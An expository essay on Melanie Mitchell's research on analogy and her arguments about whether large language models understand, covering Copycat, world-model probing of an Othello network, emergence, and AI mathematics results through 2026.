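# Melanie Mitchell on AI Understanding and Existential Risk

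## Mitchell's work on analogy and the origin of her doubts

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. She works on abstraction and analogy in people and machines. Abstraction means grasping what different situations have in common beneath their surface details. Analogy means seeing that two situations share a structure and applying what is true of one to the other.

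Outside her field, people know Mitchell mostly for two doubts about AI. She doubts that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, understand the world as people do. An LLM is a neural network trained first to predict the next word of text and then to converse, write code or solve problems. She also doubts that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and she argued against that claim in the 2023 Munk Debate. Her doubt about understanding goes back to the 1980s, before LLMs existed, and to a program that made analogies between strings of letters.

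### Career

Mitchell was teaching mathematics at a New York high school when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book on minds, machines and self-reference by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she sought out Hofstadter and persuaded him to give her an internship, though she had taken only a handful of computer science courses. She then applied to graduate school at the last minute and followed him to the University of Michigan, where they spent six years on Copycat, a program that makes analogies.

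She finished her doctorate in 1990, during one of the slumps in funding and confidence that the field calls "AI winters". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls being advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Much of her work over the next two decades was on other subjects, chiefly genetic algorithms (programs that search for solutions by imitating evolution) and cellular automata. She held posts at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Oregon Graduate Institute and Portland State University. She was also among the first resident faculty of the Santa Fe Institute, where, according to the institute's *New book* (2019), she pioneered the programme in adaptive computation and started the online teaching platform. She is now the institute's James B. Alley Jr. Professor. General readers are more likely to know her through *Complexity: A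 Guided Tour* (2009), *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), or her AI newsletter, which shares the later book's subtitle.

### Why analogy

Hofstadter thought analogy was the important thing in intelligence. On Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of x* (2021), Mitchell described his interest as the unconscious analogies that people make all the time. He did not mean the "shoe is to foot as glove is to hand" analogies of school tests. Someone makes an unconscious analogy when she hears a friend's story and replies that the same thing happened to her. The events were different, but she has recognized in them what mattered in her friend's story.

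Mitchell (2021) illustrates this point with the concept of a bridge in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*. The vision systems of the time could label a photograph of the Golden Gate. People can also understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song and bridging the gender gap, and can say what lies on either side of that last bridge. They learn these uses without being taught each one. In Hofstadter's view, a concept is "a package of analogies", so someone who lacks the analogies has only a label.

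Mitchell argues that analogy is central to understanding because no situation repeats exactly. Anyone who copes with a new situation must treat it as a version of something familiar, which means making an analogy. A system that can't do this will be brittle, performing well on inputs like those in its training but failing unpredictably on inputs that differ a little. Her usual example is a self-driving car that meets something slightly outside its training and has no earlier experience to map it onto.

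This claim is so broad that analogy covers nearly all of thinking, and it is hard to say what observation would count against it. Mitchell and Hofstadter responded by narrowing the problem until a program could attempt it.

### How Copycat solves a puzzle

Copycat works only with letters of the alphabet. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people say ijl, because they describe the first change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and do the same to ijk. The answer ijd is also possible (replace the rightmost letter by d), but few people find it satisfying. The rule has to be applied more flexibly to iijjkk. Applied literally, it gives iijjkl, which ignores the obvious pairs. Someone who treats the pair kk as the counterpart of the single letter c gets iijjll.

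The string xyz is harder because z has no successor. Many people answer xya, but Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (1989), ruled that out by making the alphabet stop at z, because they wanted the solver to get stuck. The solver can get unstuck by noticing that abc starts at the beginning of the alphabet, just as xyz stops at the end. If a corresponds to z, then c corresponds to x, "successor" becomes "predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

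Copycat keeps its concepts in a network called the Slipnet. Each node is the core of a concept, such as *first*, *last* or *successor*. A link between two nodes records how they are related and how easily one can replace the other, a substitution that Mitchell and Hofstadter call a slippage. How easily two concepts can be swapped changes during a run. For example, when the node *opposite* becomes active, the program treats *first* and *last* as more alike and swaps them more easily.

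The program perceives the puzzle through small pieces of code called codelets. One might detect that b follows a, while another might mark two letters in different strings as a possible match. No central controller directs them. The program picks each codelet at random, with better odds for those that look promising, so it develops good readings of the puzzle faster but still occasionally explores poor ones.

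A number called the temperature, which runs from 100 down to 0, controls how random these choices are. It is high when the program has built little coherent structure and falls as the structure becomes more coherent. This approach is based on John Holland's analysis of a slot machine with two arms of unknown payoff. The best policy is to keep trying both arms, but to give exponentially more pulls to the one that has paid better so far.

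The run on xyz that Mitchell and Hofstadter published goes like this:

1. The temperature starts at 100. Codelets find the successor relations inside abc and xyz and match c with z, since both are rightmost. The temperature drops to 76, then 71.
2. The program forms the rule "replace rightmost letter by its successor" and sees both strings as groups that rise from left to right. Everything fits, and the temperature falls almost to zero. For ijk this would be the end of the matter.
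3. The program tries to apply the rule and can't. The temperature jumps back to 100, which lets existing structures break up. Because z caused the trouble, its node becomes highly active, and the activation spreads to *alphabetic-last* and from there to *alphabetic-first*.
4. A match between a and z, which the program had no reason to consider before, is now possible. It brings two slippages with it, *leftmost* to *rightmost* and *first* to *last*.
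5. Under pressure from that match, the program rereads xyz as a group that runs from right to left by predecessors. The temperature is down to 60 and still falling. The translated rule tells it to replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor, and out comes wyz.

This run was lucky, because at the time Copycat rarely found wyz. On most runs it either never matched a with z or soon dropped the match. Its more usual answers were xyd, yyz and xyz, the last of which came from taking the rule to be "replace every c by d". Even so, it was unusual for a program of its day to abandon a reading that had seemed nearly perfect and build another because the first had failed.

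Mitchell thought rival programs left out this ability to re-perceive. The best known was the Structure-Mapping Engine, built on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that people match relations in preference to surface features. It takes two situations already written out as logical statements (the planets revolve around the sun, the electrons around the nucleus) and finds the best mapping between them. A system with this engine at its core solved 56 of the 60 problems in a standard version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, but people had first divided the images into objects for it. Mitchell objects that deciding what the objects and relations are is most of the task, and that people do it together with the mapping. The engine's developers have disputed this.

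Mitchell herself lists Copycat's limitations: she and Hofstadter built the concept network by hand, the program learned no new concepts, it never had to recall a relevant situation from memory, and its tuning was "somewhat ad hoc". Nobody found a way to scale it up to domains people care about. So Copycat shows one way that concepts could adapt to a situation, but it can't show that a system built differently, such as a network trained on enormous amounts of text, must lack the ability. The puzzle format outlasted the program, and decades later researchers gave LLMs puzzles of the same kind.

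### The barrier of meaning

In 1986 the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Mitchell used the phrase as the title of the last part of her 2019 book. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) explains it as the belief that people actually understand the situations they meet, while even the most advanced AI systems do not yet have a human-like understanding of the concepts their makers try to teach them. She adds that this lack "may underlie" the systems' brittleness.

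In October 2018, Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song brought thirty researchers to Santa Fe for three days to discuss AI and the "barrier of meaning". The participants all shared the intuition that current systems lacked understanding, but none of them could define it or say exactly what was lacking. Instead, they listed things that accompany understanding in living creatures, including early knowledge of objects and causes, the ability to extend a concept to new cases, and knowledge of one's own thinking. One participant proposed as a test that a machine that understands "jump" should jump when told to without hitting the ceiling, recognise jumping in others, and act it out with two fingers. Another doubted that understanding was a single thing and put the burden of proof on those who thought it was.

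In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Mitchell brings the idea to general readers. She argues that AI had made real progress on narrow tasks but was still far from human general intelligence, and that the missing part was understanding. She warns against trusting such systems more than they deserve.

The prologue, "Terrified", is about Hofstadter's fear of AI. In May 2014 he and Mitchell visited Google to meet about twenty of its engineers, several of whom had gone into AI because of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He told them he found their work frightening. He had once predicted that no mere chess program would beat every human player, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Then a program called EMI composed a mazurka in the style of Chopin, and many of the music faculty at a leading conservatory thought Chopin had written it. Hofstadter was afraid that creativity and feeling would prove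 easy to produce, a "bag of tricks", and that machines would leave people behind as relics. He was not worried that machines would turn malicious.

The engineers were puzzled, and so was Mitchell. Some of them expected human-level AI within thirty years. She thought it was more than a hundred years away, though she left wondering whether she had underestimated the technology. Hofstadter was troubled by the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of self-improving machines, but Mitchell had read Kurzweil and found him largely ridiculous. He based his case on the exponential growth of hardware, and she thought knowledge of how intelligence works was not growing exponentially. Hofstadter and Mitchell agreed that a machine could think in principle, but he feared that AI would succeed too easily, while she worried about people relying on systems that only seemed to have succeeded.

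The gap widened in 2023. The online post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* recounts that Hofstadter had been an energetic critic of OpenAI's earlier language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. But when Amy Jo Kim asked him in *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview posted that June, which of his old ideas mattered most now, he said he had to start assigning meaning to the words that systems like ChatGPT produce. He was applying a criterion from his 1979 book, that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time. He added that if there was meaning there were ideas, and if there were ideas there was thinking. Another post, *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, quotes him comparing the pace of progress to "an oncoming tsunami" and calling it conceivable that AI systems would destroy humanity.

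Mitchell did not follow Hofstadter. Both still valued analogy, but they were looking at different evidence. Hofstadter was impressed by how coherent the output had become over a wide range of subjects, despite its errors. Since Copycat, Mitchell had judged systems by how they respond when the situation changes and the obvious reading fails.

### Four fallacies

In 2021, about a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT, Mitchell argued in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that experts kept predicting human-level AI too soon because of four mistaken assumptions.

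1. *Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.* Admirers called Deep Blue, and later GPT-3, a step towards general AI. Mitchell borrows a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.
2. *Easy things are easy and hard things are hard.* Machines have found Go and mathematical problems easier than walking down a crowded pavement or holding a conversation. People get this backwards because they are unaware of how much their own minds do without effort.
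3. *The lure of wishful mnemonics.* The phrase is Drew McDermott's, from 1976, for the habit of describing programs in words like "understand" and "learn" and then believing the words. Mitchell extends it to benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items that researchers use to score AI systems, which often carry the name of a broad skill and measure a thin slice of it.
4. *Intelligence is all in the brain.* Most AI research has assumed that a mind can do without a body, whereas Mitchell cites evidence from neuroscience, psychology and linguistics that human thought depends on perception, action and emotion.

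Some of the fallacies have held up better than others. Conversation was one of her examples of what is hardest for machines, and LLMs now converse fluently. Asked in the same year whether systems like GPT-3 would learn to abstract if they had enough data, she told Quanta Magazine, "I don't think so." In the summer of 2026, she said in the magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could take AI so far. The second fallacy should not reassure anyone, because if tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, AI could succeed in mathematics or science without first acquiring common sense. The third still applies in full because it concerns how people describe and test AI systems, and improving the systems does not make a badly named test more accurate.

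The fourth matters most to her later views, because she used it to object to scenarios of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual abilities. She argued that such scenarios imagine a machine that plans brilliantly but has no common sense about what its makers want. In people, reasoning is bound up with emotion, selfhood and a commonsense grasp of the world, and she thought it "not at all clear" that these can be separated. The evidence she cites is about humans, though, and a machine with a different history might not be put together the same way.

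## Her case that language models do not understand as people do, and the case against it

Mitchell soon considered whether machines might understand in their own way. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, she and David Krakauer, her colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, published *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023), which sets out the arguments over whether LLMs understand language and the world it describes.

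They describe two camps. One holds that LLMs truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. Its members cite the quality of the text, the improvement as models grow, and benchmarks on which Google's PaLM often equalled or beat people. The other camp's members reply that a network trained only to predict words has learned the form of language without its meaning. In their view, people know what a tickle is because they have felt one, while an LLM can only connect the word to other words.

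In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so some who agreed may have thought that the models of 2022 understood nothing. In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner trace such disputes to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are, which may be why better models have not ended the disputes.

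### Correlations and concepts

Mitchell and Krakauer distrust test scores because of cases like that of BERT, an early language model. One test item gave the argument that felons should be allowed to vote, and that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose which statement fitted this argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. Across the full test, it did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing. It had used a shortcut, an unintended pattern that gives right answers without the ability the test was meant to measure.

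On this account, people rely on concepts, which are mental models of things, situations and themselves that include knowledge of what causes what. With concepts, people can generalize from a few cases, imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and explain themselves to others. Mitchell and Krakauer compare the growth of human understanding to astronomy's move from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity, in which the theories became more compact and more causal.

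But they admit that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition. They also ask whether correlations on a vast enough scale could do everything that human understanding does, and whether it would then still make sense to call them "spurious". They suggest that AI may have produced new kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems. LLMs would do best on problems that need huge amounts of recorded knowledge, while people would do best where knowledge is limited and causes matter.

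This thesis is modest and hard to refute. Mitchell and Krakauer accept that any test of a very large model might contain subtle correlations that let the model score almost perfectly without humanlike understanding. If so, no score could show whether the model understands as people do, and the evidence would have to come from its errors or from inside the network.

### Jagged intelligence

By 2026 Mitchell was relying mostly on the models' errors. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she credits AI with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with help on long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. She asks why a system that outdoes people at advanced mathematics sometimes fails at a primary-school problem. "Jagged intelligence" refers to this unevenness. Skill at one kind of problem often predicts skill at similar ones in people, but not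 in AI.

One of her examples is a word problem about Oliver, who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant details like this. Companies have replaced those models several times since, so the study doesn't show how often the newest ones make this mistake. Mitchell's claim is about the general pattern, and she can cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and not an AI sceptic, who said in autumn 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

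She traces the jaggedness to how LLMs learn. People learn by intervening in the world, and they care about what happens to them. An LLM learns by predicting the next word, and in her view it has no body, sense of self, or desires of its own. In a March interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought having one makes learning more efficient. She cites no comparison of similar systems with and without bodies or drives, so her explanation is still a conjecture.

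In July the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked her on Quanta Magazine's podcast what would count as evidence that a system understood. She doubted that there was any single thing called real understanding, and mentioned a philosopher who had divided it into 25 types. She and her collaborators are looking at different dimensions of it. For example, a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways at questions about it. Deep understanding might just be understanding along many of these dimensions. This idea is easier to work with than the "barrier of meaning" because researchers can test one dimension at a time. It also means that new models could close the gap with human understanding gradually, without crossing a single barrier.

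Mitchell concedes that she is surprised at how far training on human data has taken AI. She also accepts that LLMs have grasped the syntax of language, and that language at this scale carries an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. Earlier in 2026 an AI system solved the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had left open, by joining two parts of mathematics in a new way, and she was willing to call that creative.

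### Minds or libraries

Alison Gopnik, Henry Farrell and other scholars, whose work Mitchell discussed on the podcast Many Minds (2026), think it is a mistake to compare an LLM to a mind at all. They call an LLM a cultural technology, like writing, the printing press, libraries and markets, that gives people access to what others have learned. Mitchell presents the view sympathetically. She argues that the choice of comparison has practical effects, for example in copyright law, where a mind that reads a book and thinks about it does not infringe, but a library that hosts illegal copies does.

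The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield takes the opposite view in *These Strange New Minds*, which Mitchell reviewed for the TLS (2025). He thinks people can learn meaning in two ways, by seeing a spider in its web or by learning from language that "spider" goes with "web". Most people use both. A chatbot trained only on text has just the second, so its thinking will be very different from theirs, but Summerfield sees no reason to deny that it thinks. He proposes a Duck Test, under which we assume that something that swims and quacks like a duck probably is one.

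Mitchell answers with the "Eliza effect". Eliza was a 1960s chatbot that filled in templates such as "Tell me more about X", and its users often believed it understood them deeply. She adds that Summerfield conflates the question of whether any machine could have a mind with the question of whether today's LLMs do. She accepts that a machine could have one but doubts that today's LLMs do. She also finds it strange to describe the Library of Congress as more knowledgeable than every living person.

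It would be just as strange to say that the Library of Congress had solved one of Erdős's problems. Libraries hold what people have already written, but LLMs now produce programs and proofs that nobody had written before. Mitchell doesn't rely on the library comparison alone, though. In the July interview she also took up the idea of AI as an alien intelligence, which does make it a sort of mind.

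### The argument from prediction

Sutskever gave the best-known argument against Mitchell's view in a 2023 interview, which she quotes in her newsletter post *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). He calls text "a projection of the world". People wrote it about real things, so its patterns come from those things. A network that learns to predict many different texts accurately will therefore learn about what produced them, including people's hopes and motives. In his view, it ends up with a world model, an internal representation of how things work that it can use to predict and plan.

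Mitchell explains how LLMs are trained with a sentence that also illustrates Sutskever's point: "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…" A network that predicts "deserved" or "expected" as the next word, rather than "grapes", has learned something about grades and how people feel about them, though how much is unclear. Sutskever's argument works if a model of the world is the easiest way for a network to predict text. But a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable weights might instead store a vast number of narrow rules.

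*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes the opinion of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, that digital computers working on a large scale are "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than brains and could soon outstrip people in intelligence. This is compatible with Mitchell's view that LLMs don't understand as people do, because a machine could learn quite differently from people and still come to know more.

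### A game board inside a network

The clearest evidence for Sutskever's view comes from a small network trained on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8×8 board and flip the opposing tiles they surround. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network, which was of the same type as an LLM, on 20 million sequences of legal moves. The sequences contained only labels such as E3 and D3, with no information about a board or rules, yet the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

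To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square. A probe is a small separate program that takes the network's internal activity as input and predicts whether the square is black, white or empty. Simple (linear) probes did badly. More powerful ones were right about 98% of the time, but Mitchell was not convinced, because a powerful probe can compute the board's state even if the network's activity only records the moves.

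Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, later repeated the experiment with one change, and the result made Mitchell reconsider. His probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of whoever had just moved. With these labels, even simple probes were right 99.5% of the time. When Nanda and his collaborators altered the network's internal record of the board, its predictions of legal moves changed to match. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. Other groups have found similar evidence in networks trained on chess and on simple mazes.

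So a network can learn to represent a board it has never seen, just by predicting moves. Mitchell still questions what kind of representation it learns. In 2024 a group of student researchers reported that the network seemed to work out the board from a "bag of heuristics", or many local rules. One rule was roughly that if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now count as "yours". Some of the rules contradict each other, but together they almost always get the board right. Mitchell thinks that if the network works this way, it has something closer to Ptolemy's epicycles than to a compact model, and couldn't easily adapt to a 10×10 board.

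Her judgements of this case are not quite consistent. In the newsletter post from February 2025, she accepts that the network uses its record of the board to predict moves. In their paper, revised that September, she and the Krakauers call the evidence for this "only weak". She also thinks people use heuristics alongside their world models, so finding heuristics in a network can't by itself show that it understands nothing.

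Othello is also a tiny world with strict rules. Mitchell concluded in 2025 that nobody yet had strong evidence of abstract world models in LLMs trained on human writing in general. She told Riley in March 2026 that she didn't think LLMs had that kind of capacity yet.

### Doing more with less

Mitchell suspects that people form abstract models because they have too little working memory and energy to learn millions of rules the way an LLM can. Krakauer and colleagues include a similar idea in their definition of intelligence.

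AI researchers often call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow. On three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Krakauer and colleagues don't think a jump like this is enough to show emergence. In physics, a property is emergent when it allows a new and simpler description of a system, as when engineers describe a fluid by its mass and pressure and ignore the individual molecules. To show an emergent capability in an LLM, researchers would have to find a compact structure of this kind inside the network and show that it produces the behaviour.

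Emergent intelligence is more demanding, since it requires using a few compact ideas, often linked by analogy, to solve a wide range of problems efficiently. One such idea is the inverse square law, which physicists have carried from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. A calculator contains many efficient methods but can't connect them. Krakauer and colleagues describe an intelligent person as doing "more with less". They conclude that LLMs, which do "more with more", show emergent capability at best.

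They also cite an experiment on learning from instruction. Monkeys and people can both learn, through long trial and error, which arbitrary symbols go together in each of two contexts, and a characteristic pattern of activity then forms in the hippocampus. Verbal instruction can produce the same pattern in a person within minutes. They write that nobody has demonstrated this in an LLM. Still, an LLM changes its behaviour at once when a user gives it new instructions, so the difference may be smaller than they suggest.

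The larger difficulty is that a system can be powerful without being economical. Krakauer and colleagues themselves expect many LLM capabilities to exceed human ones, as calculators have long exceeded human arithmetic. By their definition, a system could outdo people at every task and still not count as intelligent. That may be a sensible way to use the word, but we can infer little from it about what AI will be able to do unless wasteful systems also turn out to be limited.

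### Tasks and jobs

Mitchell thinks language models are limited in at least one way that matters to most people. Researchers test AI on tasks, such as classifying an image or writing code to a specification. She argues in The Yale Review that a job is more than a collection of tasks, because the person doing it has to see how the tasks relate and adapt when circumstances change. She also quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study the social effects of AI, as saying that tasks that are easy to measure with a benchmark are less likely to resemble professional work.

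Her example is radiology. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years neural networks would do better. Ten years later, Mitchell writes, AI has replaced no radiologists and there is a dire shortage of them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results of a large Swedish trial. About 106,000 women had either ordinary screening, by two radiologists without AI, or screening by radiologists who used AI. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

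Mitchell writes that benchmark performance "rarely predicts" what AI can do in the real world. In this trial, though, AI helped with actual patients and took over a large share of a skilled task. But radiologists were still doing the screening, which fits her point that a job can remain after its tasks are automated. The shortage she mentions is weaker evidence than it looks, because demand for scans and rules about who may sign off a diagnosis also affect how many radiologists a hospital needs, and a short-staffed hospital can hand work to AI without dismissing anyone. Radiology is also only indirect evidence about LLMs, since both Hinton's forecast and the trial were about systems that read images.

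### Mathematics after July 2026

Pure mathematics is a harder case for Mitchell, because a computer can check so much of the work. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates AI's ability to solve some of the hardest mathematical problems to around the middle of May 2026. In the July interview Strogatz predicted that pure mathematics might soon "expire" as a human pursuit. Mitchell asked whether that would mean machines were on their way to taking over everything, or whether it would be like Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little in other fields. She leaned towards the second, saying that even if AI solved all of Erdős's problems, the average person would not have to fear for their job.

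AI's results that autumn went well beyond Erdős's problems. In September OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

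On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof by working with the company's model Claude. It is more than 250,000 pages long, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

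Mitchell's usual objections to benchmarks don't apply to these results. No model could have memorized a proof that didn't exist, and a valid proof is still valid if the model found it by a shortcut. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weaker than it was, because Deep Blue only played chess, while Claude also converses and writes code. Mitchell drew much the same distinction in the interview, when Strogatz reminded her of an older program that had mastered one Atari game but couldn't transfer its skill to anything else. She said that program was limited to one game, but LLMs are "trained on everything". So if LLMs do lack humanlike understanding, that has not stopped them from solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

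Mitchell can still reply that mathematics is unusual. In July she recalled a program by Douglas Lenat, from the 1970s as she remembered it, that looked for new mathematical ideas by combining old ones. Most of the results were junk, and a person had to pick out the few interesting ones. She wanted to know how many wrong paths the AI had gone down before it solved the Erdős problem. A proof checker rejects every failed proof automatically, so an AI can try many wrong paths without a person having to sort through them. Much of science and most ordinary work have no such checker. Mitchell can also cite her old dictum that hard things are easy for machines and easy things are hard. The autumn's proofs fit it, but it is too vague to have predicted them, because people usually find out what is easy for a machine after a machine has done it.

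Another question is what people get from such a proof. Mitchell says she once asked a panel of scientists whether AI would add to human understanding of the world, and they replied, "Why should we care about that?" Two days after Alpöge's announcement, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody had yet understood the proof. Lean requires every step that a mathematician would normally skip, so a proof of 17 million lines may still rest on a few compact ideas that nobody has yet extracted, even though it looks like a clear case of doing "more with more". The length is also little guide to how Claude helped to find the proof. Researchers would have to look inside the model to learn that, and Mitchell said in July that she didn't think anybody had worked out the right way to do so.

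## What her experiments on abstraction and analogy found

Most of Mitchell's experiments start from a test that a machine has done well on. She and her collaborators then change the test in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands it, or ask the machine for the rule behind its answer. They mostly use puzzles made of letters or coloured grids, which need little knowledge of the world, so missing facts can't easily explain a failure.

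### Clever Hans and the six principles

Her favourite illustration of this approach is Clever Hans, a horse who lived in Germany in the early 1900s and answered questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and identify the composer of a piece of music. Some observers suspected a hoax, but Hans performed just as well when his trainer was away, and a study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were real.

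Mitchell tells the rest of the story in her newsletter post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners' expressions changed slightly when Hans reached the right number, and he had learned to stop tapping when he saw this. The questioners were unaware of the change, and Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

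Psychologists who study animals and babies have long had to test minds that can't explain themselves. Mitchell takes six principles from their work for testing AI:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in anything that behaves like a person.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments to rule out other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to find out whether success carries over to new ones.
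4. Investigate how the system gets its answers.
5. Separate performance, which is what a system does on a given test, from competence, the underlying ability that the test is meant to reveal.
6. Study the failures, and publish negative results.

She thinks AI researchers largely ignore the second. In her July 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, she described an AI system that was good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. As a control, researchers withheld the diagrams, and the system could still answer because the wording of the questions gave the answers away.

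Psychologists make such mistakes too. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it back down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. A second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, the babies chose the pusher instead. The first team disputed this, but in 2024 a repeat of the experiment in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says that people learned something from this 17-year argument, whereas AI researchers seldom repeat each other's experiments.

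### Letter puzzles in altered alphabets

One such argument is about the letter puzzles that Copycat was built to solve. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu of UCLA reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter puzzle. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. But GPT-3's training text might have included similar puzzles. To test this, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in their *Response* (2023), gave the model puzzles in a made-up alphabet.

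Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and about 260 people. Some puzzles came with an alphabet that had 2 to 20 letters out of order. If e and m have swapped places, for example, the successor of d is m, so abcd changes to abcm and ijkl has to become ijke. Other puzzles used symbols such as % and & instead of letters. On the simplest puzzles, the models' accuracy fell sharply with these altered alphabets, while people's stayed high. The difference was smaller on harder puzzles, because both people and models did badly on them even with the normal alphabet.

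Lewis and Mitchell had mixed results with other kinds of analogy. In one test, the solver fills in the missing entry in a grid of digits. Moving the gap from its usual corner made the models perform much worse and had no effect on people, but replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. When the task was to choose which of two stories matched a third, the order of the choices affected the models' answers but not people's.

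Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that there had been misunderstandings about their original test materials. They also presented evidence that language models can solve the altered puzzles. This is hard to settle partly because a model that isn't bad at analogy could still fail such a puzzle by losing track of the new alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell checked for this by asking the models which letter came before or after another, and they usually answered correctly. That makes losing track a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a whole puzzle requires several such steps.

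Claire Stevenson, Mitchell and two colleagues then compared adults, eight-year-olds and LLMs on analogy puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. In their paper, *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024; published in a journal in 2026), the children and adults carried the skill over to the unfamiliar alphabets, but the models did not. If eight-year-olds can do this, the altered puzzles can't require much skill beyond making the analogy.

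The models that Lewis and Mitchell tested are now old, and none was a reasoning model, meaning an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning models later did far better on another kind of puzzle.

### ARC and ConceptARC

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells and what each one turns into. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with every cell correct. A very simple puzzle might have these two examples:

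- blue, red, green → red
- red, blue, green, blue, red → green

The rule is to keep only the middle colour, so a new row of blue, yellow and grey should become yellow. Real ARC puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and can be hard even for people. Chollet designed them to require only basic concepts, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

The winning program in a 2020 contest solved 21% of a hidden set of puzzles. Four years later, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on another hidden set, or 88% when it used much more computing power. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

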